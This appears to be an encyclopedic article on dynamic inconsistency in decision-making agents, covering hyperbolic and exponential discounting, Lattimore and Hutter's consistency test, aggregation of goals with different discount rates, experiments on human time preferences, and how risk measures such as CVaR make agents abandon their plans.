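# Dynamic inconsistency in agents with non-additive or non-exponentially discounted goals

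## What does it mean for an agent to reject its own earlier plan?

Dynamic inconsistency, which economists also call time inconsistency, is a conflict between the plans that one agent makes at different times. The agent works out the best plan by its present objective. Later, although everything has gone as it expected, it ranks a different plan higher and drops the first one. The agent can be any person, firm, government or computer program that chooses repeatedly and ranks its options by some rule.

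In a common example from Lattimore and Hutter's *Time Consistent Discounting* (2011), some people prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days, but reverse that preference 30 days later, when the choice is between $100 today and $110 tomorrow. The only change is that both payments are 30 days closer.

Impatience of this kind is one reason an agent can reject its earlier plan. An agent can also do so because it judges uncertain prospects by something other than their average, such as the average of the worst tenth of outcomes, or because its goal concerns a whole course of events and cannot be divided into separate daily scores. The standard theory of choice over time rules out all three causes by assumption, so it is the natural place to start.

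### Histories, policies and objectives

Suppose that at each step an agent takes an action, receives a reward (a number) and makes an observation. Its history is everything it has done, received and observed so far. A policy, or plan, is a rule that gives an action for every history the agent might reach. Lattimore and Hutter use this set-up, which is the usual one in reinforcement learning, the branch of computer science that deals with programs acting for reward.

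A policy contains more than a schedule does, because it specifies what to do in each history that could come about. For example, the schedule "picnic on Saturday" becomes a small policy when it is expanded to "picnic on Saturday if it is dry, museum if it rains."

An objective is the rule an agent uses to rank policies at a given time. The agent's objectives on day 0 and day 10 may produce different rankings. The agent's "later self" is the same agent on day 10, choosing by the objective it has then.

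The standard objective goes back to the economist Paul Samuelson, who proposed it in 1937. In the notation of Shefrin (2025), in *Changing Utility Functions and Two-System Economic Models*, a person who consumes the amounts c₁, c₂, c₃ and so on at successive dates assigns the whole sequence the value

u(c₁) + δu(c₂) + δ²u(c₃) + …

where u measures the satisfaction from consumption at one date and δ is a number between 0 and 1. For an agent that receives rewards, the rewards take the place of the satisfactions. If the outcome is uncertain, the agent uses the expected value of the sum, that is, its average weighted by probability.

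This objective is additive, meaning that it sums one term for each date, and each term depends only on what happens at that date. Shefrin notes that Samuelson himself recognised how restrictive this is, since it leaves no room for the memory of past consumption or the anticipation of more. The objective also discounts exponentially, so each further step of delay multiplies a reward's weight by the same factor. With a factor of 0.9, rewards one, two and three days away have weights of 0.9, 0.81 and about 0.73. Lattimore and Hutter mention that such weights can be justified by supposing that the agent has a fixed chance of dying at each step, here one in ten, and will care about nothing afterwards.

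### A choice between 10 and 15

The next example still sums the rewards but weights them differently. An agent can take a reward of 10 on day 10, or wait and receive 15 on day 11. It weights each reward by 1/(1 + delay in days), a simple case of hyperbolic discounting. These weights fall steeply at first and slowly later. One day of delay halves the value of a reward available now, but takes only about 8 per cent off the value of a reward ten days away.

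| Day on which the agent compares | Value of 10 on day 10 | Value of 15 on day 11 | Preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.91 | 1.25 | 15 |
| 5 | 1.67 | 2.14 | 15 |
| 8 | 3.33 | 3.75 | 15 |
| 9 | 5 | 5 | tie |
| 10 | 10 | 7.5 | 10 |

On day 0 the agent plans to wait for the reward of 15 instead of taking the reward of 10. It prefers the 15 until day 9, when it values the two equally. On day 10, when the 10 is available and the 15 is still a day away, it takes the 10.

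An exponential discounter faced with the same choice never rejects its earlier plan, however impatient it is. Whichever day it compares the two rewards, the value of 15 on day 11 divided by the value of 10 on day 10 is 1.5 times its daily discount factor. If the factor is 0.9, the ratio is 1.35 and the agent waits. If the factor is 0.6, the ratio is 0.9 and the agent plans from the beginning to take the 10.

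Philosophers tend to draw the reversal as two curves. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007) plots the present value of a small early reward and that of a larger later one, and each curve rises as its reward's date approaches. The agent's preference reverses where the curves cross, on day 9 in the running example.

### The definition

Lattimore and Hutter define time consistency for an agent that has a separate set of discount weights for each time. Each set determines which policy is best. The weights are time consistent if, in every environment the agent could face, the best policies for any two times give the same action at every history from the later of those times onward.

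An agent is dynamically inconsistent when, in some environment, there is a history at which the best policy under an earlier objective requires one action and the best policy under a later objective requires another. In the running example, that history is ten uneventful days, after which the day-0 policy requires "wait" and the day-10 policy requires "take the 10". This definition does not depend on discounting, so it also applies to agents whose objectives are not weighted sums.

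Because the definition refers to every environment, inconsistency is a property of the agent's objectives rather than of a single episode. If the later reward is raised from 15 to 30, the hyperbolic agent waits, since on day 10 it compares 10 with 15 (half of 30). Its weights are as inconsistent as before, but they don't lead it to reject its plan in this environment.

An agent also does not reject its plan merely because its valuations change. The exponential agent values the 15 more highly each day as it approaches, but its valuation of the 10 rises in the same proportion, so their ranking stays the same. A tie is not a rejection either. On day 9 the plan to wait is still one of the best available, and an agent that settled ties in favour of its old plan would keep to it that day.

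### Strotz's statement of the problem

Strotz (1955) gave the problem its first formal treatment in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, although he credited Samuelson, Hayek and Allais with earlier allusions to it. He imagined a person who must spread a fixed stock of goods over a period of time. The person chooses the best plan as of today and starts to follow it. Strotz asked whether the person would keep following it if free to reconsider.

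A person can reject an earlier plan even when nothing unexpected has happened. Suppose a person has 110 units to consume over three days, discounts by 1/(1 + delay), and gets satisfaction equal to the logarithm of each day's consumption. Shefrin explains that, for this measure of satisfaction, the best plan divides the stock in proportion to the discount weights. On the first day the weights are 1, 1/2 and 1/3, so the plan is 60, 30 and 20. The person consumes 60, leaving 50 as expected. But on the second day the weights for the two remaining days are 1 and 1/2, so the best division of the 50 is now about 33 and 17. The third day gets about three units less than first planned, and the person ends up consuming a sequence (60, 33, 17) that he or she never chose as a whole.

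Strotz explained why a person might reject an earlier plan by drawing a distinction that he thought economists commonly overlooked. A person may give special weight to drinking champagne next 26 September because the date is a certain distance away, or because it is that person's birthday. In the first case, called sliding discounting, the weight changes as the day approaches, while in the second, called anchored discounting, it stays the same. Strotz showed that if the weights slide, only exponential ones will in general keep a person to the original plan.

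A questionnaire answered on a single day can't show whether a person will later reject their own plan; one has to ask again when the time comes to carry it out. Shefrin gives the example of a person who, on the same day, prefers $1 today to $2 tomorrow but also prefers $2 in 26 days to $1 in 25 days. If the weight this person gives to money depends on how far away it is, he or she will take the dollar after all in 25 days. If the weight depends on the calendar date (because there is a bill to pay today, for instance, and none next month), the person will wait for the $2 as planned.

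### What the definition leaves out

People change their minds for many reasons, most of which do not involve dynamic inconsistency. The most common is learning something new. Someone who planned a picnic but goes to the museum because it is raining has changed the action but not the policy, which already provided for rain. George Ainslie, who has written at length on hyperbolic discounting, says expected utility theory assumes that a person's motives change only when new information arrives. The theory therefore leaves out "a fundamental human mistrust of future selves", which hyperbolic discounting predicts.

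The definition also excludes unforeseen changes of taste. A person who saves for a boat and then unexpectedly loses all interest in sailing has not rejected the earlier plan in this sense, because it was the best plan for the tastes the person had reason to expect. Strotz explicitly assumed that his consumer's tastes do not change unexpectedly. The consumer keeps the same discount function but applies it from a later date. The hyperbolic agent could therefore have written out the whole table above on day 0. The definition does include changes of objective that the agent can foresee. Lattimore and Hutter let the weights vary with the agent's age, since humans tend to become less short-sighted as they grow older. Because the conflict is predictable, an agent that understands itself can prepare for it.

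The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also discusses people whose preferences stay fixed but form a cycle, such as a person who prefers job A to job B, B to C, and C to A. Such a person can make a series of choices that ends badly. But none of the three jobs is the best choice, so there is no optimal plan for a later self to reject.

The case most easily confused with dynamic inconsistency in the present sense comes from economic policy. Kydland and Prescott (1977), in *Rules Rather than Discretion*, consider a government with a fixed objective that everyone agrees on. It would be best if nobody built houses on a certain flood plain, but if houses are built there, it is best to protect them with dams and levees. If the government could convince people that it would never build the dams, nobody would build houses on the plain. But people expect that once the houses are there, the government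 will find protection worth its cost, so they build the houses and the government then builds the dams.

As in the running example, the government's best plan for dams on the flood plain changes although nothing unexpected has happened, but the cause is different. Before anyone builds on the plain, the policy on dams affects both how safe the plain is and how many people choose to live there. Once people have built, the policy can no longer affect that choice, so a government deciding again ignores that effect. The conflict would disappear if people's present choices did not depend on the policy they expect. The running example involves no other people, and the conflict arises because the agent's own ranking changes.

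Kydland and Prescott (1980), in *A Competitive Theory of Fluctuations*, point out that the policy problem remains even when the government's only aim is the welfare of a representative individual, so it does not require a government at odds with its citizens. Economists use "time consistency" both for this problem and for conflicts between an agent's own objectives at different times, which obscures the difference. The citation of the *Sveriges Riksbank Prize in Economic Sciences in Memory of Alfred Nobel 2004*, which Kydland and Prescott shared, uses the term for the policy problem. From here on, dynamic inconsistency means a conflict between an agent's own objectives at different times.

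### The possible responses

It is not obvious which self should prevail. Strotz compared the person over time to a family of brothers. The oldest controls the income from an estate and divides it according to how much he cares about each of them, but every year the oldest dies and the next takes over, who has his own favourites. An outsider who wants to respect the family's wishes must choose which brother's wishes to follow. Strotz thought the ethical questions "basically unanswered if not unanswerable".

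The agent still has to do something, and the literature offers it five courses:

- It can ignore the conflict, following whichever plan looks best at the moment and assuming, wrongly, that its later selves will carry it out.
- It can bind its later selves by removing or penalising some of their options in advance, as Odysseus did when he had his crew tie him to the mast before they passed the Sirens.
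- It can hold to the plan with no binding device, because it adopted the plan, which some philosophers defend under the name of resolute choice and Strotz considered irrational.
- It can plan around its later selves, predicting what they will do and choosing its best action in that light, which game theorists analyse as an equilibrium among the selves.
- It can choose another objective, one on which all its selves agree, and Strotz supposed that parents and social pressure teach most people to do something close to this when they teach them thrift.

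## Which discount functions make an agent change its plan?

An agent needs one of these responses only if its objectives at different times conflict. For an agent that adds up weighted rewards, this depends only on the weights, so one can check for a conflict without knowing anything about its environment.

### The ratio of weights between two dates

Suppose an agent with sliding weights must choose between a reward on day 10 and one on day 11. Only the ratio of the two weights affects its choice, since doubling both would change nothing. On day 0 this is the ratio of the weights for delays of 11 and 10 days, on day 1 for delays of 10 and 9 days, and by day 10 for delays of 1 and 0. The agent makes the same trade-off on all these days only if the ratios are equal, which means that the weights are exponential.

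In Strotz's example, a person who decides in 1956 how to divide consumption between 1957 and 1958 will confirm the decision in 1957 if the relative importance of the two years is still the same. His proof treats time as continuous. The best plan spreads the available stock of goods so that a little more consumption would add the same weighted satisfaction at every date, since otherwise the person could gain by moving consumption from one date to another. A plan that meets this condition today will meet it again later only if the weight declines at the same proportional rate at every delay, which means the discount function must have the form λ(t) = kᵗ, where λ(t) is the weight at delay t and k is a constant.

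Strotz called this the "harmony case" and thought it special enough to need a rationale. He found that the same condition follows even when satisfaction at one date depends on earlier and later consumption and on several goods at once, provided that the present date affects only the discount weights.

Hyperbolic weights fail the test. In the running example, the ratio is about 0.92 on day 0 and 0.5 on day 10. On day 0 the agent therefore plans to wait for any later reward above about 10.9, but on day 10 it will wait only for one above 20. If the later reward is between those amounts, the agent reverses its plan.

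### A test for any family of weights

Lattimore and Hutter, whose agent may have a different set of weights for each day, extended Strotz's result beyond sliding weights. Write wₖ(t) for the weight that the agent gives on day k to a reward on day t. By their Theorem 13, the agent is time consistent exactly when, for every day k, there is a number αₖ such that

wₖ(t) = αₖ × w₀(t) for every day t from k onwards.

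In words, each later set of weights must be a multiple of the first set on the days that remain.

This condition is sufficient. On day k, the agent can affect only the rewards from day k onwards. If the condition holds, the value it now gives to any way of continuing is αₖ times the value under its day-0 weights. Multiplying the value of every plan by the same positive number does not change their ranking, so the plan that was best under the old weights is still best under the new ones.

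To show that the condition is also necessary, Lattimore and Hutter use an environment with only two policies. One brings a reward of a on day s and the other a reward of b on day t, where both days are still to come on day k. The proof then runs as follows:

1. Choose a and b so that the agent is indifferent on day 0, which means that a × w₀(s) = b × w₀(t).
2. A consistent agent must also be indifferent on day k. Suppose it strictly preferred a. One could then raise b very slightly, so that the agent strictly preferred b on day 0 and still preferred a on day k, and its plans would conflict.
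3. Hence a × wₖ(s) = b × wₖ(t), and the ratio of the two weights on day k equals their ratio on day 0.
4. The same holds for every pair of remaining days, so dividing wₖ(t) by w₀(t) gives the same number for all of them. That number is αₖ.

A similar argument covers weights of zero. If an agent gives a day no weight on day 0 but positive weight on day k, its preference can be reversed by offering it a choice between a large enough reward on that day and a tiny reward on a day that has positive weight at both times. On day 0 the agent prefers the tiny reward, but on day k it prefers the large one.

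Strotz's result follows from the theorem. If the weights slide, then on day 1 the agent gives day t + 1 the same weight that it gave day t on day 0, which is w₀(t). By the theorem, this weight also equals α₁ × w₀(t + 1). So w₀(t) = α₁ × w₀(t + 1), and each further day of delay divides the weight by the same number, α₁.

The theorem's condition holds for any anchored weights, because an agent that keeps its day-0 weights has every αₖ equal to 1. Such an agent could count one day ten times as much as any other, or ignore every Tuesday, and never reject a plan. Even hyperbolic weights are consistent if the agent keeps measuring the delay from day 0. On day 10 of the running example, it would still give the two rewards weights of 1/11 and 1/12, so it would wait for the 15. An agent with sliding weights that could rewrite itself would have a reason to anchor them in this way. Lattimore and Hutter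 point out that every consistent family of weights is anchored, apart from scaling.

In *Some Common Confusions about Hyperbolic Discounting*, Rasmusen gives an example in which each year keeps its own discount rate as time passes. The rates are 10 per cent for the first year, 6 for the second, 5 for the third and 7 for the fourth, so the weights on the ends of those years are 0.909, 0.857, 0.816 and 0.763. These weights do not fall by a constant factor. But once the first year has passed, the person divides all the remaining weights by 0.909, so their ratios do not change.

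Conversely, an agent can discount exponentially every day and still be inconsistent. Suppose it uses a daily factor of 0.6 on day 0 and 0.9 by day 10. On day 0 it plans to take the 10 rather than wait a day for the 15, since 15 × 0.6 is 9. On day 10 it waits, since 15 × 0.9 is 13.5. Each set of weights is exponential, but the later set is not a multiple of the earlier one. The agent abandons its plan because it has become more patient, a change it could have predicted on day 0.

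### The common discount functions

With this test one can classify the discount functions that economists and computer scientists use most.

| Discounting | Weight on day k of a reward on day t | How the weights behave | Consistent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | δᵗ⁻ᵏ | slide, but keep their ratios | yes |
| Hyperbolic | 1/(1 + κ(t − k)) | slide | no |
| Quasi-hyperbolic | 1 if t = k, otherwise βδᵗ⁻ᵏ | slide | no, if β is below 1 |
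| Receding horizon | 1 if t − k is less than H, otherwise 0 | slide | no |
| Fixed lifetime | 1 if t is less than m, otherwise 0 | anchored | yes |
| None | 1 | never change | yes |

In the hyperbolic case, a smaller κ makes the agent more far-sighted. A separate technical problem is that the weights sum to infinity over an endless future. Lattimore and Hutter mention a common fix, which is to raise 1 + κ(t − k) to a power slightly above 1. This makes the sum finite, but the weights still depend only on the delay t − k and are not exponential, so the inconsistency remains.

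The economist David Laibson proposed quasi-hyperbolic discounting in 1997 as a simpler substitute. It multiplies the value of a reward by an ordinary discount factor δ for each step of delay, and once more by β if the reward is not immediate. Both numbers are between 0 and 1. With β = 0.7 and δ = 0.9, the weights for delays of 0, 1, 2 and 3 days are 1, 0.63, 0.57 and 0.51. The first day of delay reduces the value by 37 per cent, and each later day reduces it by a further 10 per cent. Such an agent ranks two future rewards in the same way until the day the nearer one becomes available. In the running example, it prefers the 15 by the same ratio on every day from 0 to 9, but on day 10 it takes the 10, since 15 × 0.63 is about 9.5. The conflict is always between the agent's present self and all its other selves, which makes this form convenient for economic models.

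An agent with a receding horizon cares equally about the next H steps and not at all about anything later. Programs that play games by searching a fixed number of moves ahead work like this. With H = 3, such an agent plans on day 8 to take the 10 on day 10, because day 11 is beyond its horizon. On day 9, day 11 is within the horizon, so the agent decides to wait for the 15. Its reversals therefore favour the later reward, and in some environments it keeps waiting and never collects anything.

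A fixed lifetime also gives weights of 1 up to a cut-off and 0 after it, but the cut-off is a fixed date, so the weights on the remaining days do not change as that date gets closer. Lattimore and Hutter see two drawbacks: the designer has to know the agent's lifetime in advance, and one cannot study the agent's long-run behavior.

An agent that doesn't discount at all is also consistent, but the sum of its rewards may be infinite, so it has to be restricted to environments where rewards eventually dwindle. Some researchers prefer this approach because the environment itself can represent the advantages of early rewards and the risks of delay. Lattimore and Hutter agree that it is elegant and allows more complex preferences over time, but add that explicit discount weights let whoever controls the agent directly adjust how short-sighted it is.

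### Averaging goals that have different discount rates

Non-exponential weights often come from combining exponential ones. Suppose an agent has two equally important goals and discounts one by a factor of 0.9 per step and the other by 0.5. If a reward serves both goals equally and arrives after t steps, the agent gives it an overall weight equal to the mean of 0.9^t and 0.5^t, which is not exponential in t.

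| Delay | Weight at 0.9 | Weight at 0.5 | Mean | Mean divided by the mean one step earlier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | |
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| 2 | 0.81 | 0.25 | 0.53 | 0.76 |
| 3 | 0.73 | 0.13 | 0.43 | 0.81 |
| 5 | 0.59 | 0.03 | 0.31 | 0.87 |
| 10 | 0.35 | 0.001 | 0.17 | 0.90 |

The step ratio climbs towards 0.9 as the delay grows, because the impatient goal counts for almost nothing at long delays. The mean therefore falls steeply at first and slowly later, like a hyperbola. Suppose the agent can have 10 on day 10 or 13 on day 11. On day 0 it plans to wait, because the later reward is worth about 13 × 0.9 = 11.7 relative to 10 for the earlier one. On day 10 the step ratio for waiting one more day is only 0.7, so the later reward is worth 13 × 0.7 = 9.1 and the agent takes the 10.

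Pitis (2023), in *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards*, gives an example with work and play. At each step the agent either plays, for a reward of 0.5 with a discount factor of 0.5, or works, for a reward of 0.3 with a discount factor of 0.9. It values a plan by adding up the discounted rewards from both activities. Working forever is worth 3.00, playing once and then working forever is worth 3.20, and playing twice before working forever is worth 3.18. The agent therefore plays now and plans to work from the next step on. At the next step it faces the same choice with the same values, so it plays again. It ends up playing forever, which it values at only 1.00.

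One might hope to find some better way of combining the goals. Pitis proves that there is none, given four conditions:

- Each goal, and the combination, ranks uncertain prospects by their expected value.
- Each goal, and the combination, is dynamically consistent.
- If every goal is indifferent between two prospects, so is the combination.
- The method works for any set of goals and gives each of them some influence.

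Another background assumption is that preferences depend only on the agent's present state, not on how it got there. This is the Markov property.

The proof combines two known results. The first, a theorem by the economist John Harsanyi, shows that the conditions on expected value and indifference force the combination to be a weighted sum of the goals' values, with the same weights in every state. The second shows that dynamic consistency forces the combination to apply a single discount factor to whatever follows a given action in a given state. Now take two plans for tomorrow that score equally on the work goal but differently on the play goal. Any difference in their combined value comes from the play goal, so from today's standpoint it must be multiplied by that goal's discount factor, 0.5. If the plans instead differ only on the work goal, the difference must be multiplied by 0.9. A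 single factor can't be both 0.5 and 0.9, but the conflict would not arise if the goals had the same factor.

Pitis avoids this change of plan by making each goal's weight depend on the history. After each step, the agent multiplies each goal's weight by that goal's own discount factor. In the example, after one step, play has weight 0.5 and work has weight 0.9. Working from then on is worth 0.9 × 3.00 = 2.70, while playing once more first is worth 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.9 × 3.00 = 2.68, so the agent starts work as planned.

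This is anchoring again, because on day 1 the agent gives each goal the importance that it assigned to that goal for day 1 when looking ahead from day 0. To do this, it has to remember one extra number for each goal, which is a small case of state augmentation. If the discount factors are constant, a count of the steps so far is enough. Pitis also allows factors that depend on the state and the action, and the numbers then depend on the path the agent has taken.

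With this remedy, the agent's initial preferences govern all its later choices, even if its preferences have since changed or it serves successive generations of people. Pitis considers this a strong argument against requiring consistency over long periods. He proposes a compromise in which the agent keeps most of its accumulated weights at each step and mixes in a little of its current preferences.

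He tries this in a version of the example where the agent's taste shifts over ten steps from constant play to playing once in every ten. With no memory of earlier weights, the agent plays for five steps before it settles into the new pattern, and this course of action is worth 2.635 by its original preferences. With a memory factor of 0.9, it plays once, works for 14 steps and then adopts the new pattern, for a value of 3.105. With full memory the value is 3.200, but the agent never adopts the new pattern. In this example, the compromise is only slightly worse than full memory by the original preferences, but it leaves the agent only approximately consistent.

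Economists have found the same problem in societies whose members discount at different rates. Earlier work suggested that such a society must be inconsistent unless one member dictates its choices. Millner and Heal argue in *Collective Intertemporal Choice* that it can be consistent if its preferences over given delays can change with the date.

### Uncertainty about a constant risk

Discounting can also reflect the risk that a promised reward never arrives. Sozou (1998), in *On hyperbolic discounting and uncertain hazard rates*, models this risk with a hazard rate, the chance per unit of time that the reward is lost. A constant, known hazard rate justifies exponential weights, just as a constant chance of dying does. If the rate is constant but unknown, the agent must average the exponential curves for all the rates it considers possible.

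The review *A Computational Analysis of Aberrant Delay Discounting in Psychiatric Disorders* states the condition under which this average is exactly hyperbolic. Let f(λ) be the probability density that the agent assigns to each hazard rate λ. Then the condition is

∫ f(λ) e^(−λt) dλ = 1/(1 + kt), with the integral taken from 0 to infinity.

The density f(λ) = (1/k) e^(−λ/k), which has a mean hazard rate of k, satisfies it. An agent with these beliefs thinks low rates are more likely than high ones. If a reward is still there after a long delay, its hazard rate is probably low, so waiting another day adds little risk.

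This would explain why a sensible person gives hyperbolic answers when asked today, but not why that person later rejects the plan, because someone who waits also learns about the hazard. Suppose that k is 1 and that the same hazard threatens both rewards in the running example. On day 0 the agent gives them weights of 1/11 and 1/12. If nothing has been lost by day 10, that is evidence of a low hazard rate, and the chance of surviving until day t rises to 11/(1 + t). This is 11 times the day-0 weight for every remaining day, so the agent passes Lattimore and Hutter's test. It values the 15 at 15 × 11/12 = 13.75 and waits for it. Its weights are still hyperbolic in the delay, but k has fallen from 1 to 1/11.

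Uncertainty about the hazard would make the agent dynamically inconsistent only if it returned to its original beliefs every morning and ignored the days it had already survived.

Suppose an agent thinks its chance of surviving each step is equally likely to be 0.9 or 0.5. Its weights on day 0 are the means in the table above. After one safe step, it multiplies the probability of the first hypothesis by 0.9 and that of the second by 0.5. Pitis's remedy multiplies the importance of work and play by the same two numbers, respectively. The uncertain agent has a reason to make this adjustment, because surviving the step is evidence about its chance of survival. The agent with two goals observes nothing that gives it such a reason, so its designer has to build the adjustment in.

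### Reversals in human choice

Many experiments have found that people's answers do not fit sliding exponential weights. According to the textbook chapter *Exponential discounting anomalies*, Green and colleagues gave people hypothetical choices with sums up to $500 against $1,250. In one case, people chose between $20 now and $50 in three months, and then between $20 in a week and $50 in three months and a week. People who took the smaller amount when it was close switched to the larger one when the same delay was added to both. Kirby and Herrnstein (1995), in *Preference Reversals Due to Myopic Discounting of Delayed Reward*, shortened the delays to both rewards instead, and 34 of their 36 subjects switched from the larger, later reward to the smaller, earlier one.

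These experiments compare choices at different delays, which cannot by itself show that people abandon their plans. Halevy (2015), in *Time Consistency*, put the question to his subjects again when the date had come, and separates three properties of their choices:

- *Stationarity*: on a given day, the person's ranking of two payments depends on the amounts and on the gap between their dates, and not on how far off they are.
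- *Time invariance*: the person ranks payments at given delays in the same way whenever the question comes up. Sliding weights have this property.
- *Time consistency*: the person ranks the same two dated payments in the same way whenever the question comes up.

Any two of stationarity, time invariance and time consistency imply the third. Experiments in which people violate stationarity therefore show time inconsistency only if we assume time invariance, which Halevy set out to test.

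His subjects were first-year economics students at the University of British Columbia. Each chose repeatedly between $100 now and an amount from $99 to $110 a week later, and between $100 in four weeks and the same range of amounts in five weeks. Four weeks later, the students chose again between an immediate payment and one a week later. A second experiment used a gap of five weeks and paid the students only for their later choices, so that they could not use one decision to offset the risk in another. In both experiments, most students were paid from parallel lists with amounts a tenth as large.

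| Pattern of choices in the $100 lists | Main experiment (117 students) | Second experiment (59 students) | Time consistent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stationary and time invariant | 41 | 22 | yes |
| Neither stationary nor time invariant, but consistent | 15 | 3 | yes |
| Stationary, not time invariant | 25 | 12 | no |
| Time invariant, not stationary | 12 | 6 | no |
| None of the three properties | 24 | 16 | no |

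About 48 per cent of the students in the main experiment and 42 per cent in the second were exactly consistent. Ignoring differences of a dollar raises the shares to 60 and 56 per cent. Strotz's explanation, in which a person always applies the same non-exponential discount function to delays measured from the current date, fits only the 12 students in the main experiment who were time invariant but not stationary. Only 3 of those 12 were more impatient about immediate payments than about distant ones.

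Twice as many students had stationary preferences on the first day and then changed them, like the agent whose daily factor moves from 0.6 to 0.9, but not all of them became more patient. Of the 61 inconsistent students in the main experiment, 37 were more impatient when the date arrived than they had planned to be, which is not significantly more than half.

Halevy suspects that some students were short of cash. In the main experiment, 25 students always chose the immediate payment in at least one of the two lists that offered one, and only 4 of them gave time-invariant answers. If the shortage was unexpected, their change of mind is not dynamic inconsistency. Without these 25 students, the share who were exactly consistent rises to 55 per cent. The 15 students who were consistent but not stationary fit the account of uncertain risk. A student might doubt that the experimenter will pay in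 a month's time, but be willing to wait another week once the money is there.

Money may also be the wrong thing to test, since a person can receive it on one day and spend it on another. Halevy reports that Augenblick, Niederle and Sprenger found that subjects made consistent choices about money but inconsistent ones about when to do unpleasant work. He thinks their design may explain the difference, because subjects made their first decisions about work in a laboratory and their later ones online.

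## Why do risk measures make an agent change its plan?

So far the agent has judged uncertain plans by their average, and its conflicts have come from weighting dates differently. An agent that weights every date equally can still reject its own plan if it judges the uncertain total by something other than its average.

A risk measure gives an uncertain outcome a single number that need not be its average. This is useful when we want an agent to avoid rare harms. Rigter (2022), in *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, gives the example of an aggressive medical treatment that works best for most patients but harms a few. One may prefer a milder treatment, even if most patients do slightly worse on it.

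### Why an average can be taken in stages

Suppose a fair coin is about to be tossed. On heads, the agent gets 0. On tails, it chooses between a sure 4 and a gamble that pays 10 or 2 with equal probability.

There are two ways to work out the average of the plan to gamble. One is to use the three possible totals directly: ½ × 0 + ¼ × 10 + ¼ × 2 = 3. The other is to start from the end. After tails the gamble has an average of 6, so before the toss the plan has an average of ½ × 0 + ½ × 6 = 3. The two methods always agree, because

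E[X] = E[ E[X | first step] ],

where X is the total reward and E[X | first step] is its average once the first step is known.

An agent that maximises an average keeps to its plan because its choice on tails affects only the second term of the sum. That term is half the value that the choice will have after tails, so whatever is best after tails is also best before the toss. Discount weights that pass Lattimore and Hutter's test keep an agent to its plan for the same reason.

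### CVaR, quantiles and variance

Conditional value at risk, or CVaR, is the average of the worst stated fraction of outcomes. For a total reward X and a fraction α, it is

CVaR_α(X) = max over s of { s − (1/α) × E[max(s − X, 0)] }.

The expectation in this formula is the average amount by which the reward falls short of a threshold s. The best threshold is the reward that separates the worst fraction α of outcomes from the rest. *Statistical robustness and time consistency in risk averse optimization* (Shapiro and Li, 2026) gives the formula for costs, where high numbers are bad, and calls the measure average value-at-risk. In *Controlled Markov Processes with AVaR Criteria for Unbounded Costs* (Uğurlu, 2018), α is instead the fraction left out, so a level of 0.95 refers to the worst 5 per cent.

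A quantile is a single point in the distribution. The 60 per cent quantile is the smallest amount for which the reward has at least a 60 per cent chance of being that amount or less. Financial firms use extreme quantiles of their losses, which they call value at risk. *Tight Approximations of Dynamic Risk Measures* (Iancu, Petrik and Subramanian, 2012) reports that risk managers typically calculate value at risk over ten days at the 1 per cent level, and that the same measure is often applied afresh at each date.

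The mean-variance objective, common in the theory of investment, subtracts a penalty for spread from the average:

E[X] − λ × Var(X).

Here Var(X) is the average squared distance of the reward from its mean, and λ determines how much the agent dislikes spread.

### The coin and the gamble

Suppose the agent in the coin example maximises the average of the worst 75 per cent of outcomes. Before the toss, it compares two plans:

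- If it plans to take the sure 4, it has a 50 per cent chance of 0 and a 50 per cent chance of 4. The worst 75 per cent consists of all the zeros and half of the fours, so the plan is worth (0.5 × 0 + 0.25 × 4)/0.75 = 1.33.
- If it plans to gamble, the worst 75 per cent consists of the zeros and the twos, so the plan is worth (0.5 × 0 + 0.25 × 2)/0.75 = 0.67.

The agent therefore plans to take the sure 4. If the coin then comes up tails, the worst 75 per cent of the gamble consists of all the twos, which have a probability of 0.5, and half of the tens. The gamble is therefore worth (0.5 × 2 + 0.25 × 10)/0.75 = 4.67. This is more than the sure 4, so the agent drops its plan and gambles, even though the plan already specified what to do if the coin came up tails.

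The same choice also makes agents with the other two objectives drop their plans:

| Objective | Sure 4, before the toss | Gamble, before the toss | Sure 4, after tails | Gamble, after tails | Plan dropped? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 2 | 3 | 4 | 6 | no |
| CVaR, worst 75% | 1.33 | 0.67 | 4 | 4.67 | yes |
| 60% quantile | 4 | 2 | 4 | 10 | yes |
| Mean minus 0.1 × variance | 1.6 | 1.3 | 4 | 4.4 | yes |

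The CVaR agent changes its plan because of the outcome on heads. Before the toss, the zeros on heads take up 50 of the 75 percentage points that count, which leaves 25 for tails, or half of that branch. In effect, the agent judges its options on tails by their worst half, and every outcome in the worst half of the gamble is 2. Once the coin has come up tails, the zeros are no longer possible, so the whole 75 per cent comes from the tails branch and includes some of the gamble's tens.

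This resembles sliding discounting. The agent applies the same rule on both occasions, but it recalculates the worst 75 per cent from the outcomes that are still possible, just as a hyperbolic discounter measures delay from the current date. A CVaR agent could avoid the reversal by keeping the threshold it chose before the toss.

CVaR also gives a different answer when it is calculated in stages. The gamble is worth 4.67 after tails. If this value is treated as a fixed payment and CVaR is applied again to the toss, the plan to gamble is worth (0.25 × 4.67)/0.75 = 1.56, instead of the 0.67 calculated from the totals. The staged calculation therefore ranks the plan to gamble above the plan to take the sure 4, which is worth 1.33.

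Staging makes this gamble look better, but it can make other prospects look worse. Rigter describes a process with two random steps, each with two equally likely results, that ends in one of four costs. The two highest costs are 4 and 2, so the average of the worst half is 3. Taking the worst half at each step instead gives 4, because only the path to that cost remains. The effect is greater with extreme quantiles, since the agent takes an extreme quantile of a value that is already an extreme quantile. Managers told Iancu and colleagues that such figures could be too conservative, but the researchers prove that applying a measure in stages does not always overstate the risk, even for CVaR. An agent could adopt the staged figure as its objective (a recursive risk measure), but it would then be pursuing a different goal.

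### Investors who care about mean and variance

For the mean-variance agent, the conflict comes from the way variance divides between stages:

Var(X) = E[ Var(X | first step) ] + Var( E[X | first step] ).

The first term is the average spread that remains after the toss, and the second is the spread between the averages of the two branches. The later self's calculation doesn't include the second term, because only one branch is left after the toss.

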